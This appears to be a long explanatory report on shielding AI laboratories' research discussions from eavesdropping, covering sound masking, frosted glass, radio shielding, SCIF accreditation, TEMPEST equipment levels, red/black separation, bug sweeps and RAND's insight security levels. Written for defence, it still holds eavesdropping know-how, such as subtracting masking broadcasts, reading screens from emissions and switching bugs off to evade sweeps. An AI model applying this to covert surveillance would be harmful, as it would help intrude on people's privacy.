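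The kind of noise affects how much speech a listener can recover. Software can easily remove a hum or a low rumble, because these occupy only some of the frequencies in speech. Noise that covers the same frequencies as speech is much harder to remove. Filtering hardly helped Murray in 1988 once the noise was as loud as the conversation, but current software, trained on large collections of speech, can probably do better. When speech is 15 or 20 dB quieter than steady, random noise, even this software has very little to recover, and its output would be mostly guesswork.

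Music and broadcasts are poor masks because they have pauses and a listener with a copy can subtract them. If the copy matches the noise in the recording to within 10%, subtraction removes about 20 dB, so a voice that was 20 dB quieter than the broadcast is then as loud as what remains of it. Murray still suggests a radio against the window as a quick measure, as well as a noise generator on the pane or a room without windows. The specifications for SCIFs bar noise generators that contain a radio receiver but allow recorded sound, although a listener can also subtract a familiar recording. A generator that produces fresh random noise avoids this problem. Separate generators for separate surfaces are better still, because a listener who records two panes carrying identical noise may be able to cancel it.

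### Blocking the view

The simplest protection against both telescopes and lasers is to hold the meeting in an interior room. If the example room must keep its window, closed blinds hide the whiteboard, but a laser can still pick up speech from the vibrating pane. The Department of Defense allows blinds or drapes on existing windows and prefers frosted glass for new ones.

It specifies glass with a haze of at least 90%, meaning that at least 90% of the light passing through spreads by more than 2.5 degrees. A spread of 2.5 degrees blurs each point on a screen three metres behind the glass over about 13 centimetres, which makes letters 3 mm high unreadable. An object five centimetres behind the glass blurs by only about 2 mm, so someone outside might still read large handwriting on a board that touches a frosted window.

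Mirrored window film works only while the outside is brighter than the inside. In a lit office at night the effect reverses, and people in the street can see in. Privacy filters darken a screen for someone at the side but not for someone directly behind the user. The specifications for SCIFs recommend turning screens away from doorways and adding filters or partitions where that isn't enough. The Department of Defense also rules out glass panels in the doors of secure rooms. A vestibule keeps passers-by from seeing in when someone enters.

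### A metal lining

To stop radio waves, builders line the room with metal. The waves drive currents in it, and those currents produce fields that largely cancel the waves on the other side. Shielding effectiveness expresses the result in decibels as

20 log₁₀(*E*₁ / *E*₂),

where *E*₁ is the field strength at a point without the enclosure and *E*₂ the strength at the same point with it.

An unbroken metal sheet can block radio waves even if it is thin. At 100 MHz, radio currents in aluminium stay mostly within about 8 micrometres of the surface, so household foil could in theory weaken the waves by around 100 dB. Thin foil does much less at a few kilohertz, where magnetic fields pass through it easily. At higher frequencies, most leakage comes through openings.

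The length of a slot matters more than its width. A slot of length *L* limits the shielding to roughly 20 log₁₀(*λ* / 2*L*) dB, where *λ* is the wavelength. If the seal around a door loses contact along five centimetres, the limit is about 20 dB at 300 MHz. At 3 GHz the slot is half a wavelength long, and the shielding there blocks almost nothing. A shielded door therefore needs springy metal contacts or a conductive gasket all the way round, and the metal frame must join the lining without a break.

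Cables are the other main weakness. A wire that passes through the lining picks up signals inside and radiates them outside, so each power line needs a filter that lets the low-frequency mains current through and blocks radio frequencies. Optical fibre avoids this problem for data because it carries no electrical signal. Pipes and air ducts may need a non-conductive section or a connection to ground where they cross the lining.

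Air enters through a panel of narrow metal tubes, usually a honeycomb. Each tube is a waveguide, which carries radio waves along its length only above a cutoff frequency. For a tube of width *a*, the cutoff is about *c* / 2*a*, where *c* is the speed of light. Well below the cutoff, a signal weakens by about 27 dB over each length equal to the tube's width. A tube 5 mm wide and 20 mm long has a cutoff of 30 GHz and weakens signals by about 109 dB at low frequencies and 103 dB at 10 GHz. A whole panel weakens them somewhat less, because the leakage through its many tubes adds up. An optical fibre with no metal parts can pass through a similar tube, but a wire would carry signals through at any frequency.

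### What 20, 60 and 100 dB achieve

In open air, field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so shielding of *S* decibels divides a signal's range by 10^(*S*/20). The table applies this to a signal that someone could read at 100 metres without shielding. Its last column is based on Kuhn's laptop, whose screen took 0.16 seconds to read from ten metres away. It assumes the page on the screen doesn't change while the receiver averages the frames.

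| Shielding | Field divided by | Range of a 100 m signal | Time to read the still page at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 m | 0.16 seconds |
| 20 dB | 10 | 10 m | 16 seconds |
| 60 dB | 1,000 | 10 cm | 44 hours |
| 100 dB | 100,000 | 1 mm | about 50 years |

Shielding of 20 dB would keep a signal with that range within the laboratory's own floor if the room were ten metres from every boundary, but it wouldn't help much against the neighbour on the other side of the shared wall. At 60 dB, an eavesdropper could read the page only if it stayed open for nearly two days and the receiver stayed perfectly synchronised with the screen throughout.

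The shortest ranges in the table aren't literal, because fields don't weaken in simple proportion to distance so close to a source. The table also assumes that the enclosure weakens the signal equally in every direction and at every frequency. A listener beside a worn door seal, or with access to an unfiltered cable, could receive far more than the average figure suggests. So "10 cm" means that the listener has to find a leak, not that they have to stand ten centimetres from the wall.

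### How shielding fails its test

Testers measure shielding by placing a transmitter on one side of a wall and a receiver on the other. They compare the received signal with one measured over the same distance with no wall in between, and repeat this at many frequencies and at many points, including doors and vents. The standard procedure is IEEE 299.

A separate National Security Agency standard, NSA 94-106, calls for up to 100 dB of shielding at 10 GHz and covers frequencies from 1 kHz up. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* explains that builders often confuse the standard with Directive 705, whose published specifications set no figure for radio shielding. Where a SCIF needs shielding, those specifications show foil between the boards of the walls. A room needs metal on all six sides, shielded doors, filters and waveguide vents to meet the NSA standard.

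In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* compares measurements from one room of each kind. The foil-walled room had more protection than usual, including a shielded floor and ceiling, radio-shielded doors, filters and waveguides, but it blocked on average at least 55 dB less than the NSA-type enclosure, and up to 80 dB less in places. If the enclosure achieved about 100 dB, the foil-walled room averaged at most 45 dB. ETS-Lindgren, which makes shielded enclosures, employs the first article's author and gains if customers choose the more expensive kind. But the comparison seems fair, because the foil-walled room only had to meet targets of 10 to 30 dB.

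Part of the difference came from windows. Another part comes from how walls are built, because the screws that hold the last layer of plasterboard go through the foil. The measured room didn't have that layer yet, so its shielding probably got worse afterwards. Ceilings can be even worse, because plumbers and electricians may drive hundreds of threaded rods through the metal to hang their equipment.

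Shielding also gets worse over time. Door contacts bend, dirt and corrosion get into joints, and a contractor may run a new cable through the wall without a filter. A laboratory therefore needs to repeat the test after building work and at regular intervals. A builder can often fix a sound leak by adding a masking device, but weak radio shielding may have no quick fix. Adamo Security's *Best practices for navigating TEMPEST requirements throughout the project life cycle* warns that the builder may have to remove plasterboard and add more foil. Testing the metal before covering it is much cheaper.

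According to In Compliance Magazine, no door on the market meets both the usual acoustic requirement for a SCIF and the NSA's requirement for radio shielding, so builders fit two, either in a deep frame or at each end of a vestibule.

### What makes a room a SCIF

Before construction of a SCIF begins, a site security manager writes a security plan, and an accrediting official approves it. A government TEMPEST specialist reviews the design and recommends whether to add radio shielding. The site security manager inspects the walls before the builders close them and collects evidence for the final accreditation decision. The builders are normally American firms employing U.S. citizens or permanent residents, to reduce the chance that someone hides a device in the structure.

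The location affects the requirements. Under the specifications, planners are to identify the building's other occupants and its neighbours, and may need to add protection near diplomatic missions of countries with strong technical spying. The Department of Defense similarly allows for extra protection where a room shares a wall, floor or ceiling with a non-government tenant, which alone would qualify the example room.

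People leave their phones in metal lockers outside the entrance, at least three metres from any equipment that handles unencrypted secrets. The specifications class smartphones and other devices with radio transmitters as high risk. Devices whose recording or transmitting features can be physically disabled, such as some tablets, are medium risk. An official may admit either kind only if safeguards reduce the risk to low. The room's own fire-alarm loudspeaker can also work as a microphone, so its wiring passes through an amplifier that carries sound into the room but not out.

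None of this stops an authorised person from remembering a method and repeating it elsewhere. A bug that inspectors miss is already inside the walls, though radio shielding makes it harder for the bug to transmit. The published rules do not require every SCIF to have that shielding.

That seems to be changing. Chance writes in *An Adamo security expert explains what the DIA RF memo says* that the Defense Intelligence Agency ordered shielding for all SCIFs in November 2022 and withdrew the order four days later. In July 2023, the Navy began requiring shielding in its new and renovated SCIFs. Chance, whose company advises on SCIF construction, also says that TEMPEST specialists are too few and give inconsistent advice.

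Accounts of the latest change to Directive 705 differ. In *Leasing SCIF Space*, Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025) of the law firm Holland & Knight describe a revision that requires shielding in walls, ceilings and doors, and expect many existing SCIFs to need a complete rebuild. The Security Industry Association (SIA, 2026), a trade body, describes a January 2025 memorandum that requires all SCIFs to meet the directive by the end of 2028, but its account does not mention a new shielding rule. The builder DAVIS Construction (2025) puts the new minimum shielding at 40 dB from 10 kHz to 10 GHz. If that figure is right, the shielding would cut a signal's range to a hundredth but still fall well short of the NSA standard.

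An AI laboratory can copy the construction without permission, but it can't accredit its own room. A Department of Defense SCIF begins with a government sponsor who certifies the need for it. Without a sponsor, a laboratory would have to hire its own experts, and the full NSA standard isn't public. But it could exceed the directive's requirements without the waiver that a government project needs.

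### A few rooms or a whole campus

Stolley and colleagues estimate that accreditation alone takes 12 to 18 months, and possibly longer as demand grows. If algorithms kept improving at their 2012–2023 rate, the computing needed for a given result would fall to between a third and a fifth of its starting level in those 12 to 18 months. A laboratory therefore has to start building before it has a method worth protecting, because if it waits, it will probably finish too late.

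Converting a leased office adds further delays, because the landlord may have to agree to the work and staff can't use the room during it. The lease may also require the tenant to remove everything at the end. Stolley and colleagues warn that converting an existing SCIF to the new standard may cost more than rebuilding it. Prefabricated rooms are an alternative, but the National Counterintelligence and Security Center cautions that makers' promises of accreditation without modification may be inaccurate.

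Reliable public prices for such rooms are scarce. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, who propose SCIFs for outside auditors of AI models, believe the rooms could easily be cost-effective near AI companies and universities, but leave the cost analysis for later. They also leave open how much working in one would slow an auditor down, mentioning possibilities from 20% to a factor of ten. The lost productivity may well cost a frontier laboratory more than building the room.

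Surface area still gives a rough guide to relative cost. The example room has about 100 square metres of walls, floor and ceiling to shield, so ten such rooms have about 1,000. A three-storey building for a thousand people, measuring 100 by 50 metres and 12 metres high, has an outer surface of 13,600 square metres. Shielding the whole building would take more than 13 times as much material as shielding the ten rooms. It would also be much harder to maintain, because a thousand people would put wear on the door seals every day and every water pipe and power line would need treatment.

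Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, favours applying the strictest rules only to small groups. Most laboratory staff don't need to read the complete weights, and Nevo says that putting the whole organisation in a SCIF is "very, very far from what's actually being suggested" (AI Frontiers, *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025).

That argument is weaker for methods, which researchers discuss at their desks, over lunch and on calls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect stronger protection of insights to restrict daily work more broadly than protection of weights does. Suppose a method comes up in 50 conversations, 45 of them in a perfectly secure room, and an eavesdropper has a 20% chance of catching each of the other five. The eavesdropper still has a 67% chance of catching at least one. That chance would be zero if all 50 conversations took place in the room,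 but few teams could work that way for long.

A secure zone within an ordinary office is a practical compromise. The Department of Defense recommends grouping secure rooms together, surrounding them with areas that already have access control and, in large buildings, placing the most sensitive ones in the centre, on an upper floor or in the basement. Combining several secure rooms into one larger facility with separate compartments also reduces the cost of building and maintaining them. A research team with both its desks and its meeting room inside the zone can talk about its work without booking a room first.

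## How is equipment chosen, placed and checked so that it does not leak?

Even without a metal lining, an office leaks less if its computers radiate little and sit well away from wires that leave the building. Governments grade equipment by how close an eavesdropper could get without picking up anything useful, so an office with strangers next door needs computers that radiate less than those in the middle of a fenced site. Bug sweeps, which search for hidden devices, are good at finding transmitters but usually miss an eavesdropper outside who only receives signals.

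### Equipment levels and site zones

*TEMPEST standards and guides* (Alcaras and Gaeng, 2024) divides TEMPEST standards into tests for equipment, methods for zoning sites and rules for installation. NATO's equipment standard, SDIP-27, has three levels. Level A is for equipment that an eavesdropper could listen to from about a metre away, such as from the next room. Level B assumes that any eavesdropper is at least 20 metres away, and Level C assumes at least 100 metres.

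In open air, a signal is 26 dB weaker at 20 metres than at one metre, and 40 dB weaker at 100 metres. If the emission limits are scaled to these distances, a Level C computer may produce a field about 100 times as strong as a Level A one. Outsiders can't check this, because NATO keeps the limits secret. The US government released its own test standard with the limits and test procedures blacked out. Most details of the testing are classified, according to the trade publication Test & Measurement Tips.

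Outside estimates of how much shielding the strictest NATO level requires differ widely. In *Soft Tempest*, Anderson and Kuhn (1999) understood it to be about 100 dB. They had avoided the security clearance needed to read the standard because it would have restricted their research. A page Kuhn wrote for the University of Cambridge in 2005 gives a figure of around 60 dB.

To zone a site, engineers measure how much a radio signal weakens between a room and the nearest place an eavesdropper could use. The building's walls count as extra distance. If the eavesdropper is *d* metres away and the building takes off *A* decibels, the room is as well protected as one in the open at a distance of

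*d* × 10^(*A*/20) metres.

A laboratory can therefore make up for noisy equipment with thicker walls or a more distant fence, and for a poor location with quieter equipment.

Suppose a research team works in a city tower, ten metres from the nearest space that the laboratory doesn't control. BSI, Germany's federal information security agency, publishes the minimum class of device for two grades of state secret. Level A devices emit the least, followed by Zone 1, Zone 2 and Zone 3 devices. The table combines BSI's *Availability of shielded devices* with the formula above and invented figures for the building.

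| Loss in the building | Equivalent distance | Site zone | Device for SECRET | Device for CONFIDENTIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 m | 0 | Level A | Zone 1 |
| 10 dB from ordinary walls | 32 m | 1 | Zone 1 | Zone 2 |
| 30 dB from walls and foil | 316 m | 2 | Zone 2 | Zone 3 |

If the laboratory treats its methods like SECRET material, it needs Zone 1 devices behind ordinary walls but only Zone 2 devices behind foil. For less sensitive work, foil might make special equipment unnecessary, since many unmodified commercial devices meet the Zone 3 limits. But the foil has to weaken signals enough at every relevant frequency, and cables need separate treatment because they can carry signals past the walls.

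The shortest distance in BSI's table is eight metres, so the table does not cover a desk one metre from a neighbour's office. The laboratory would need about 26 dB of shielding to make that one metre equivalent to 20 metres.

Individual machines can leak even within a certified class. BSI requires each device to pass an emission test before it handles classified information. The test covers a complete set, such as a computer, monitor, keyboard and mouse. Under BSI's *Glossary*, replacing one of these parts creates a new, untested set, so the set loses its approval if a researcher borrows a different monitor. Anderson or Kuhn once reviewed a shielded product and easily received a clear signal from it. After the manufacturer washed the gaskets in alcohol and carefully reassembled the product, the signal was undetectable.

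Kuhn and Anderson wrote in *Soft Tempest* (1998) that shielded computers cost many times as much as ordinary ones and that governments usually control their export. An AI laboratory would probably also find few certified machines with current graphics cards. Certification may not cover active attacks, because Kuhn and Anderson observed that some standards test only for signals that originate inside the device. Their evidence includes a consistent anecdote from a reader, who told them of getting data out of TEMPEST-certified American equipment by aiming a 10 GHz microwave beam at it.

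### Red/black separation

A computer with weak emissions can still leak if those emissions reach a telephone line or power cable that carries them out of the building. Red/black separation keeps equipment and wiring that carry unencrypted secrets (red) apart from those that carry encrypted or public signals (black). Every red wire should lead only to another red device or to an encryption device.

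The most detailed public rules are in NSTISSC's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), from an American government committee on the security of information systems. For sites with less than 20 metres of inspectable space, they recommend these distances:

| What to keep apart | Quietest equipment | Other equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Red computer from black equipment, power lines and outgoing wires | 50 cm | 1 m |
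| Red cable from black cable | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| Red cable from black cable, side by side for over 30 m | 15 cm | 15 cm |
| Red computer from a radio transmitter | No separate figure | 3 m |

Such short distances help because fields weaken steeply close to a small source. Below about 100 MHz, moving a wire from 5 centimetres away to 50 reduces the signal it picks up by a factor of 1,000, or 60 dB. Moving it another metre or two reduces the signal much less.

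Power lines need filters too. NSTISSC prefers to filter individual machines because one large filter for a whole building is expensive and generally works less well. It does not consider power filters a guaranteed solution. It also advises against powering red computers from the same circuit as a transmitter unless one of them has a filter.

The committee drops the filtering requirement when the building's transformer is inside the inspectable space and supplies an average load of at least 100 kilovolt-amperes, presumably because a load that large comes from many machines, whose signals mask one another. In 1995, that load meant hundreds of desktop computers. Today one rack of AI chips can draw as much, and chips working in step may reinforce one another's signals, so a laboratory shouldn't rely on this exemption for such a rack.

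Grounding gives stray currents a short path back to their source, but a long, thin ground wire can act as an antenna. NSTISSC therefore limits the length of ground connections to a twentieth of the shortest wavelength of concern, which is 5 centimetres at 300 MHz and 1.5 centimetres at 1 GHz. For the same reason, a cable's metal shield should make contact all the way round at each end. If the installer twists the shield into a loose tail and attaches it by that tail, the shield may block almost nothing at some frequencies.

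Optical fibre is simpler to keep separate than copper. Red and black fibres can run in the same duct, provided the cable has no steel strengthening wire, which would conduct signals. The converters at each end still contain electronics and need the usual spacing. Fibre can also isolate a telephone line. A filter always passes signals in the band the telephone uses, but an isolator that converts the signal to light and back can reduce unwanted signals by more than 120 dB at frequencies from zero to 10 GHz. On voice lines, though, it can't block a leak at the same frequencies as the voice.

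### Why a phone undoes the separation

A phone beside a secure computer is a black transmitter within centimetres of red wiring. When the phone transmits, its radio waves drive currents in the computer's cables. Switching circuits inside the computer can alter those currents, so the cables re-radiate some of the phone's signal with traces of the computer's data in it. Anderson and Kuhn describe this as Nonstop, the government code name for leaks carried by a nearby transmitter's signal.

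The phone transmits far more power than the computer emits. The laptop that Kuhn read from ten metres away radiated the equivalent of about 150 billionths of a watt, and a phone can transmit about 0.2 watts. If we guess that a hundred-thousandth of the phone's power picks up the data, that signal would be about 13 times as powerful as the laptop's. Outsiders can't easily tell how strong the effect is in practice, because the version of CNSS's *NONSTOP Evaluation Standard* (2002) that NSA released in 2014 has parts withheld.

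A mobile phone has a microphone, a camera and a network connection, which a hacker can use without any knowledge of radio. Even a wired desk telephone can leak speech when nobody is using it, because sound vibrates some of its components, which then generate a small electrical signal on the line.

The 1995 guidance bans wireless office equipment in secure facilities without exception. Later American rules seem to be more flexible. According to *Government RF Regulations Made Easy*, a post on a network supplier's forum, the 2014 version generally allows high-power transmitters one metre from red equipment if they are hand-held and three metres away if they are fixed. It sets no minimum distance for a transmitter that someone is only carrying through. These distances address Nonstop but don't prevent a phone from recording conversations.

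An ordinary laptop breaks red/black separation even with no external monitor plugged in, because its Wi-Fi transmitter sits centimetres from its processor. A laboratory that wants this separation needs a wired network and computers whose radios have been physically removed, or at least have no power.

### Changing what the screen sends

Kuhn and Anderson proposed protecting screens with software instead of metal shielding. On a cathode-ray screen, the sharp left and right edges of letters produced most of the radio signal useful to an eavesdropper, so they smoothed the letters horizontally by removing the top 30% of the frequencies. Users hardly noticed the change, but a receiver could no longer pick up the text, even with its antenna right beside the screen.

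The receiver was old. In later tests with better equipment, Kuhn found a reduction of just over 10 dB. That cuts the range to about a third and reduces the area where an eavesdropper can hide to a tenth. Anderson and Kuhn estimated that the technique was equivalent to roughly one site zone, which would be useful to a government with thousands of unshielded screens.

Smoothed fonts are the wrong defence for most current screens, which use digital cables. Smoothing works on analogue cables because a gentler change in brightness produces a gentler change in voltage. On a digital cable, two almost identical greys can have very different bit patterns, and Kuhn warns that smoothing may make letters easier for software to recognise.

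For digital cables, Kuhn recommends randomising the last bit of each pixel's colour. The random bits should stay the same from frame to frame, because a receiver can average away noise that keeps changing. Fernández and colleagues tested a similar defence against their own neural network. Adding faint noise, with a standard deviation of 3, to the picture on the monitor made most of the recovered text illegible, and a background that faded from white to black across the screen made the network fail completely.

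However, the network had not trained on pictures altered in this way. An eavesdropper who knew about the defence could train it on such pictures and might then recover much of the text. Both tricks cost almost nothing, so they make sense as an extra layer, but they are a poor substitute for distance or shielding. Neither stops someone from reading the screen through a telescope.

Keyboards are easier to protect. Anderson and Kuhn suggested having the keyboard check its keys in random order and encrypt each keystroke before sending it down the cable. They thought this could be enough even for demanding uses and could save about $500 per keyboard compared with shielding. If a laboratory can't get such keyboards, it can require a physical security key at login, so that a captured password alone isn't enough to log in.

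### Quieting or removing microphones

Random clock variation, which Onishi and colleagues recommend, hides a microphone's radio leak only if an eavesdropper can't track or predict the variation. Many commercial spread-spectrum clocks vary in a simple, repeating pattern, like the one Liang and colleagues reversed in graphics cards. *Fast Frame Rate Estimation in Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks on Public Systems* (2026) cites work on recovering all the information that leaks from equipment with these clocks. A spread-spectrum label on a data sheet is therefore weak evidence of protection.

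eeNews Europe reports that manufacturers could reduce leakage by placing microphones where they don't need long cables. For a wire much shorter than the wavelength, the radiated field is roughly proportional to the wire's length, so cutting it from 10 centimetres to 1 would weaken the signal by about 20 dB and reduce a two-metre interception range to about 20 centimetres. A laboratory can't shorten the wiring in laptops it already owns, but it can test models before buying hundreds of them.

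Removing the microphone or disconnecting its power stops the leak entirely and prevents a hacker from recording with it. Muting a call does not guarantee either, because software may discard the sound while the microphone keeps running. The detection method in *TickTock* can check whether the microphone is running on most laptops.

Microphones are also worth disconnecting during sensitive computing because a PC's built-in microphone picks up electromagnetic noise from the computer's calculations, as Genkin, Nissan and colleagues found in *Lend Me Your Ear*. Anyone who receives the audio of a call could therefore receive traces of those calculations without coming near the building. None of these measures protects speech from a laser aimed at the window or a phone in someone's pocket.

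### What a bug sweep can find

A bug sweep, which professionals call technical surveillance countermeasures, usually combines several kinds of search. One is a spectrum survey, in which sweepers record radio signals in the room over a wide range of frequencies and compare them with a recording made outside. A signal that is much stronger inside probably comes from a device in the room. The sweepers can then play a known sound and check whether the signal changes with it.

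Sweepers use a nonlinear junction detector to find electronics that aren't transmitting. It sends out a radio signal, and semiconductors respond at multiples of the signal's frequency, even if the device is switched off. The detector works only at close range because the returning power is proportional to 1/*r*⁶, where *r* is the distance. The power reaching the bug falls with the square of the distance, the bug's response at double the frequency is proportional to the square of that power, and the response falls with the square of the distance again on the way back. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the returning power by a factor of 64, so sweepers have to move the detector slowly over every surface.

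Physical inspectors open sockets, lift ceiling tiles, follow cables to both ends and X-ray furniture or equipment. An added component is much easier to spot if they can compare the object with a photograph or X-ray from the day it arrived. For computers that handle sensitive methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend checking the firmware periodically and, where appropriate, dismantling them to look for hidden radios, storage or keystroke recorders.

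| Eavesdropping device | Spectrum survey | Junction detector | Physical inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone with a constant transmitter | Very likely | Likely at close range | Likely |
| Bug inside a laptop that sends short bursts | Only during a burst | No, the laptop's own electronics respond too | Likely if the inspector opens or X-rays it |
| Carved seal of the Moscow type | Only while someone beams radio waves at it | No, it contains no semiconductors | Likely if the inspector opens it |
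| Coil of optical fibre | No | No | Only if the inspector recognises it |
| Antenna in a neighbour's office | No | No | No, the sweepers can't enter |
| Laser aimed from across the street | No | No | No |

A passive receiver produces faint emissions. Countries with television licences have used vans to detect these emissions and find unlicensed sets, as Kuhn and Anderson note. But a spy can shield the receiver or place it well behind the antenna, and the owner of the room can't search the neighbour's office to confirm a suspicion.

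A laser sends out no radio signal for a sweep to find. A light sensor could detect the beam, but only while the laser was in use and only if enough of the light reached the sensor.

Spies can also hide bugs from a sweep by switching them off, as the Soviets could with those in the American embassy's typewriters. Sweepers should therefore arrive without notice and avoid discussing the sweep in the room. A clean result covers only the time of the visit, so the best time for a sweep is shortly before an important meeting, with the room kept locked until the meeting starts.

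### Continuous radio monitoring

Sensors that stay in place are much more likely to catch short transmissions than a sweep lasting a few hours. Suppose a bug sends one very short burst an hour at an unknown frequency. A receiver that covers 6 GHz in slices of 50 MHz listens to each slice for 1/120 of the time. In an eight-hour sweep, it has about a 6% chance of catching at least one burst. If it stays in place for 30 days, the chance is more than 99%, though someone still has to recognise the burst as suspicious.

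That is difficult in a city, where phones, taxis and neighbouring networks keep creating new signals. Monitoring works better inside a shielded room, because the shielding blocks most outside signals. It can also detect an eavesdropper who beams radio waves at a headset, if the sensors cover that frequency. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend combining radio sensors with scans of the computer network for unregistered cameras, loudspeakers and access points. A network scan can find a forgotten smart speaker that a bug sweeper might dismiss as ordinary office equipment, but it can't find a bug that never joins the network.

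### Phones, conference systems and building controls

A laboratory can keep personal phones, watches and earbuds out of its most sensitive research areas, as SCIFs do with phones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend banning Wi-Fi and the use of removable storage without special permission. Staff who use a phone to log in will need another method, and someone with a hearing aid or insulin pump may need an exception. NSA presents its rules for wireless devices in sensitive government facilities as best practices rather than "sure-fire solutions".

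Conference equipment has many of these problems at once, since it usually includes several microphones, a loudspeaker, a camera and a network connection. Lasers and radar can pick up speech more easily from the loudspeaker than from live voices, and the loudspeaker may also act as a microphone. NSTISSC warns that the loudspeakers of intercom and paging systems can carry conversations out along their wiring in this way.

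*Injected and Leaked* reports that an attacker can single out one headset among others of the same model by realigning the antenna, so using several identical devices doesn't necessarily mask the signals from any one of them. The safest arrangement is a meeting room with no conference equipment. If remote colleagues must take part, staff can bring in a wired unit and remove it afterwards, but the room at the other end needs the same protection.

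The remaining controls concern what enters the building. The laboratory can buy computers from ordinary stock instead of announcing an order months ahead, and inspect gifts and furniture before they reach a secure area. It can escort maintenance workers and sweep the room after they leave. Some climate sensors that measure air pressure also pick up speech, so these need attention too. Frequently replacing equipment removes any bugs hidden inside it, provided the new equipment has a more trustworthy history than the old.

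## How much protection do AI laboratories need, and how much have they adopted?

By RAND's benchmarks, a laboratory that expects attacks only from criminals, industrial spies and disgruntled staff needs little more than covered windows and clear desks to protect against eavesdropping from outside. One that expects attacks from a foreign intelligence service also needs soundproof rooms, radio shielding and radio monitoring. No frontier developer appears to have publicly described a research office with all of these, and the companies' published commitments mostly concern model weights. Specialists disagree about whether the physical measures are worth their cost.

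### Twenty experts and one radio specialist

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their security levels on the judgement of 20 experts, a literature search and their own experience. Ten of the experts attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. Before the workshop, participants received worksheets for rating attacks and defences. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and collected comments from people who attend the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers. RAND published the report in July 2026.

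Eight participants specialised in security engineering or leadership, three in human intelligence, three in hardware security, and only one each in radio attacks and AI research. The list of specialisms has no category for acoustics or optics. The study is therefore better evidence of how security professionals rank threats than of what a laser or antenna can pick up.

The experts gave yes-or-no answers about whether an attack was feasible and whether a defence could stop it. RAND combined these into scores from 1 to 5, then compared the attackers' scores with the defenders' to find levels that were too weak or too strict. A high score therefore means that most of the experts thought an attack was feasible, not that it is easy or common.

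The scores for individual attacks don't seem to be in the published report. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to Appendix D for them, but that appendix is about compartmentalization, and the report's list of tables doesn't include any scores. RAND's 2024 study of model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, does list a table of scores. Readers of the newer study can't see how the experts rated side-channel attacks, or whether the radio specialist disagreed with everyone else.

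RAND describes some of the results in words. Participants consistently put human intelligence first, though RAND doesn't say how many did. Some attacks seemed feasible even for an amateur. RAND's examples, none of which involves emissions, are exposed passwords, misconfigured systems, former employees, deception of staff and tampered software.

### Where emissions enter the five levels

Each insight security level includes the measures of the levels below it and those RAND recommends for protecting weights at the same level. The table lists only the additions most relevant to eavesdropping and emissions.

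| Level | Meant to stop | Measures against eavesdropping and emissions |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | None specific |
| ISL2 | Individual professional hackers | Staff training; sharing only with teams that need the information |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | No view in through windows; clear desks and whiteboards; inspection of sensitive devices for hidden radios |
| ISL4 | Most state operations | Soundproof rooms; masking noise, including on windows; radio shielding and monitoring; privacy filters; no Wi-Fi or personal devices |
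| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations of the strongest states | SCIF construction standards; no discussion of insights outside approved areas; no remote work on them |

The large step is from ISL3 to ISL4. The better laser that Walker and Saxena tested recovered almost nothing from a person speaking normally, even at three metres. Doing much better would probably take specialists, a good position and a long wait, which fits RAND's description of a state operation. The obvious exception is a well-funded industrial spy who rents the office next door. Price alone doesn't justify the step, because the laser cost $47,000 and an ISL3 attacker may have $1 million to spend.

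Privacy filters seem to belong at a lower level than ISL4, since they cost tens of dollars and reading a screen over someone's shoulder takes no skill. A laboratory can buy them earlier, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the levels as a rough tool for calibration rather than a checklist. They also accept that a company might protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2 if it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights.

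For ISL4, RAND recommends shielding and soundproof rooms but doesn't say how many decibels they should block, so a foil-lined room and a welded steel enclosure could both fit the description. A laboratory that says it has reached ISL4 would therefore need to publish test results or show them to an auditor before anyone could judge the claim.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need ISL3 or higher within several years to start planning their buildings, staff vetting and supply chains now. They think most frontier developers might already have the measures in ISL1 and ISL2, but they did not inspect any company.

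### What one overheard room can give away

Compartmentalization divides secrets so that each person and system holds only the part they need. RAND treats it as the central principle for protecting methods, and the experts strongly agreed. It also makes physical protection cheaper, because people discuss each secret in fewer rooms.

RAND illustrates the levels with a fictional company whose training team has a recipe that saves a lot of computing. Chen, a researcher on the data team, needs to know how well the recipe works with different mixtures of data.

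With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, Chen's manager asks the training team's leader, who shares a summary. At ISL3, each team has a codeword and a list of authorised people. Someone on the training team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software records its transfer to the data team. ISL4 adds approval by two people, separate encryption keys for each team and a hidden mark in each copy so the company can trace a leak. At ISL5, the teams work in separate shielded facilities, and Chen doesn't know who is on the other team. The summary arrives on removable storage controlled by two people.

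Without compartments, an eavesdropper outside any room that either team uses might hear the recipe. At ISL3 and above, someone listening to Chen's team should learn only how the results vary with the data.

Suppose researchers discuss a method in ten rooms over a year, and an eavesdropper has a 5% chance of catching it in each. If the chances are independent, the eavesdropper has a 40% chance of catching it at least once. If the company confines the discussion to two rooms, the chance falls to about 10%, and the company has only two rooms to soundproof.

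Compartments help even more when a recipe has several parts that are useful only together. With five parts in five compartments and a 10% chance of overhearing each, an eavesdropper has a 41% chance of getting at least one part but only a 0.001% chance of getting all five. The chance of getting all five is higher in practice, because a spy who finds a good position near one team may well be able to hear another.

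A very short insight can't be divided. The rule of training on twenty tokens per parameter fits in one sentence, so anyone authorised to know it can reveal all of it in one conversation. Summaries can be valuable too. A competitor might pay well to learn which data make a training recipe work best, even without the recipe.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that ISL5's ban on belonging to several compartments is particularly hard on AI research, where people often need ideas from several areas. Someone also has to combine the teams' work. If one research director hears from every team, that director's office is the best place in the company to eavesdrop, so it needs stronger protection than any single team's room, as does any home office where the director takes calls.

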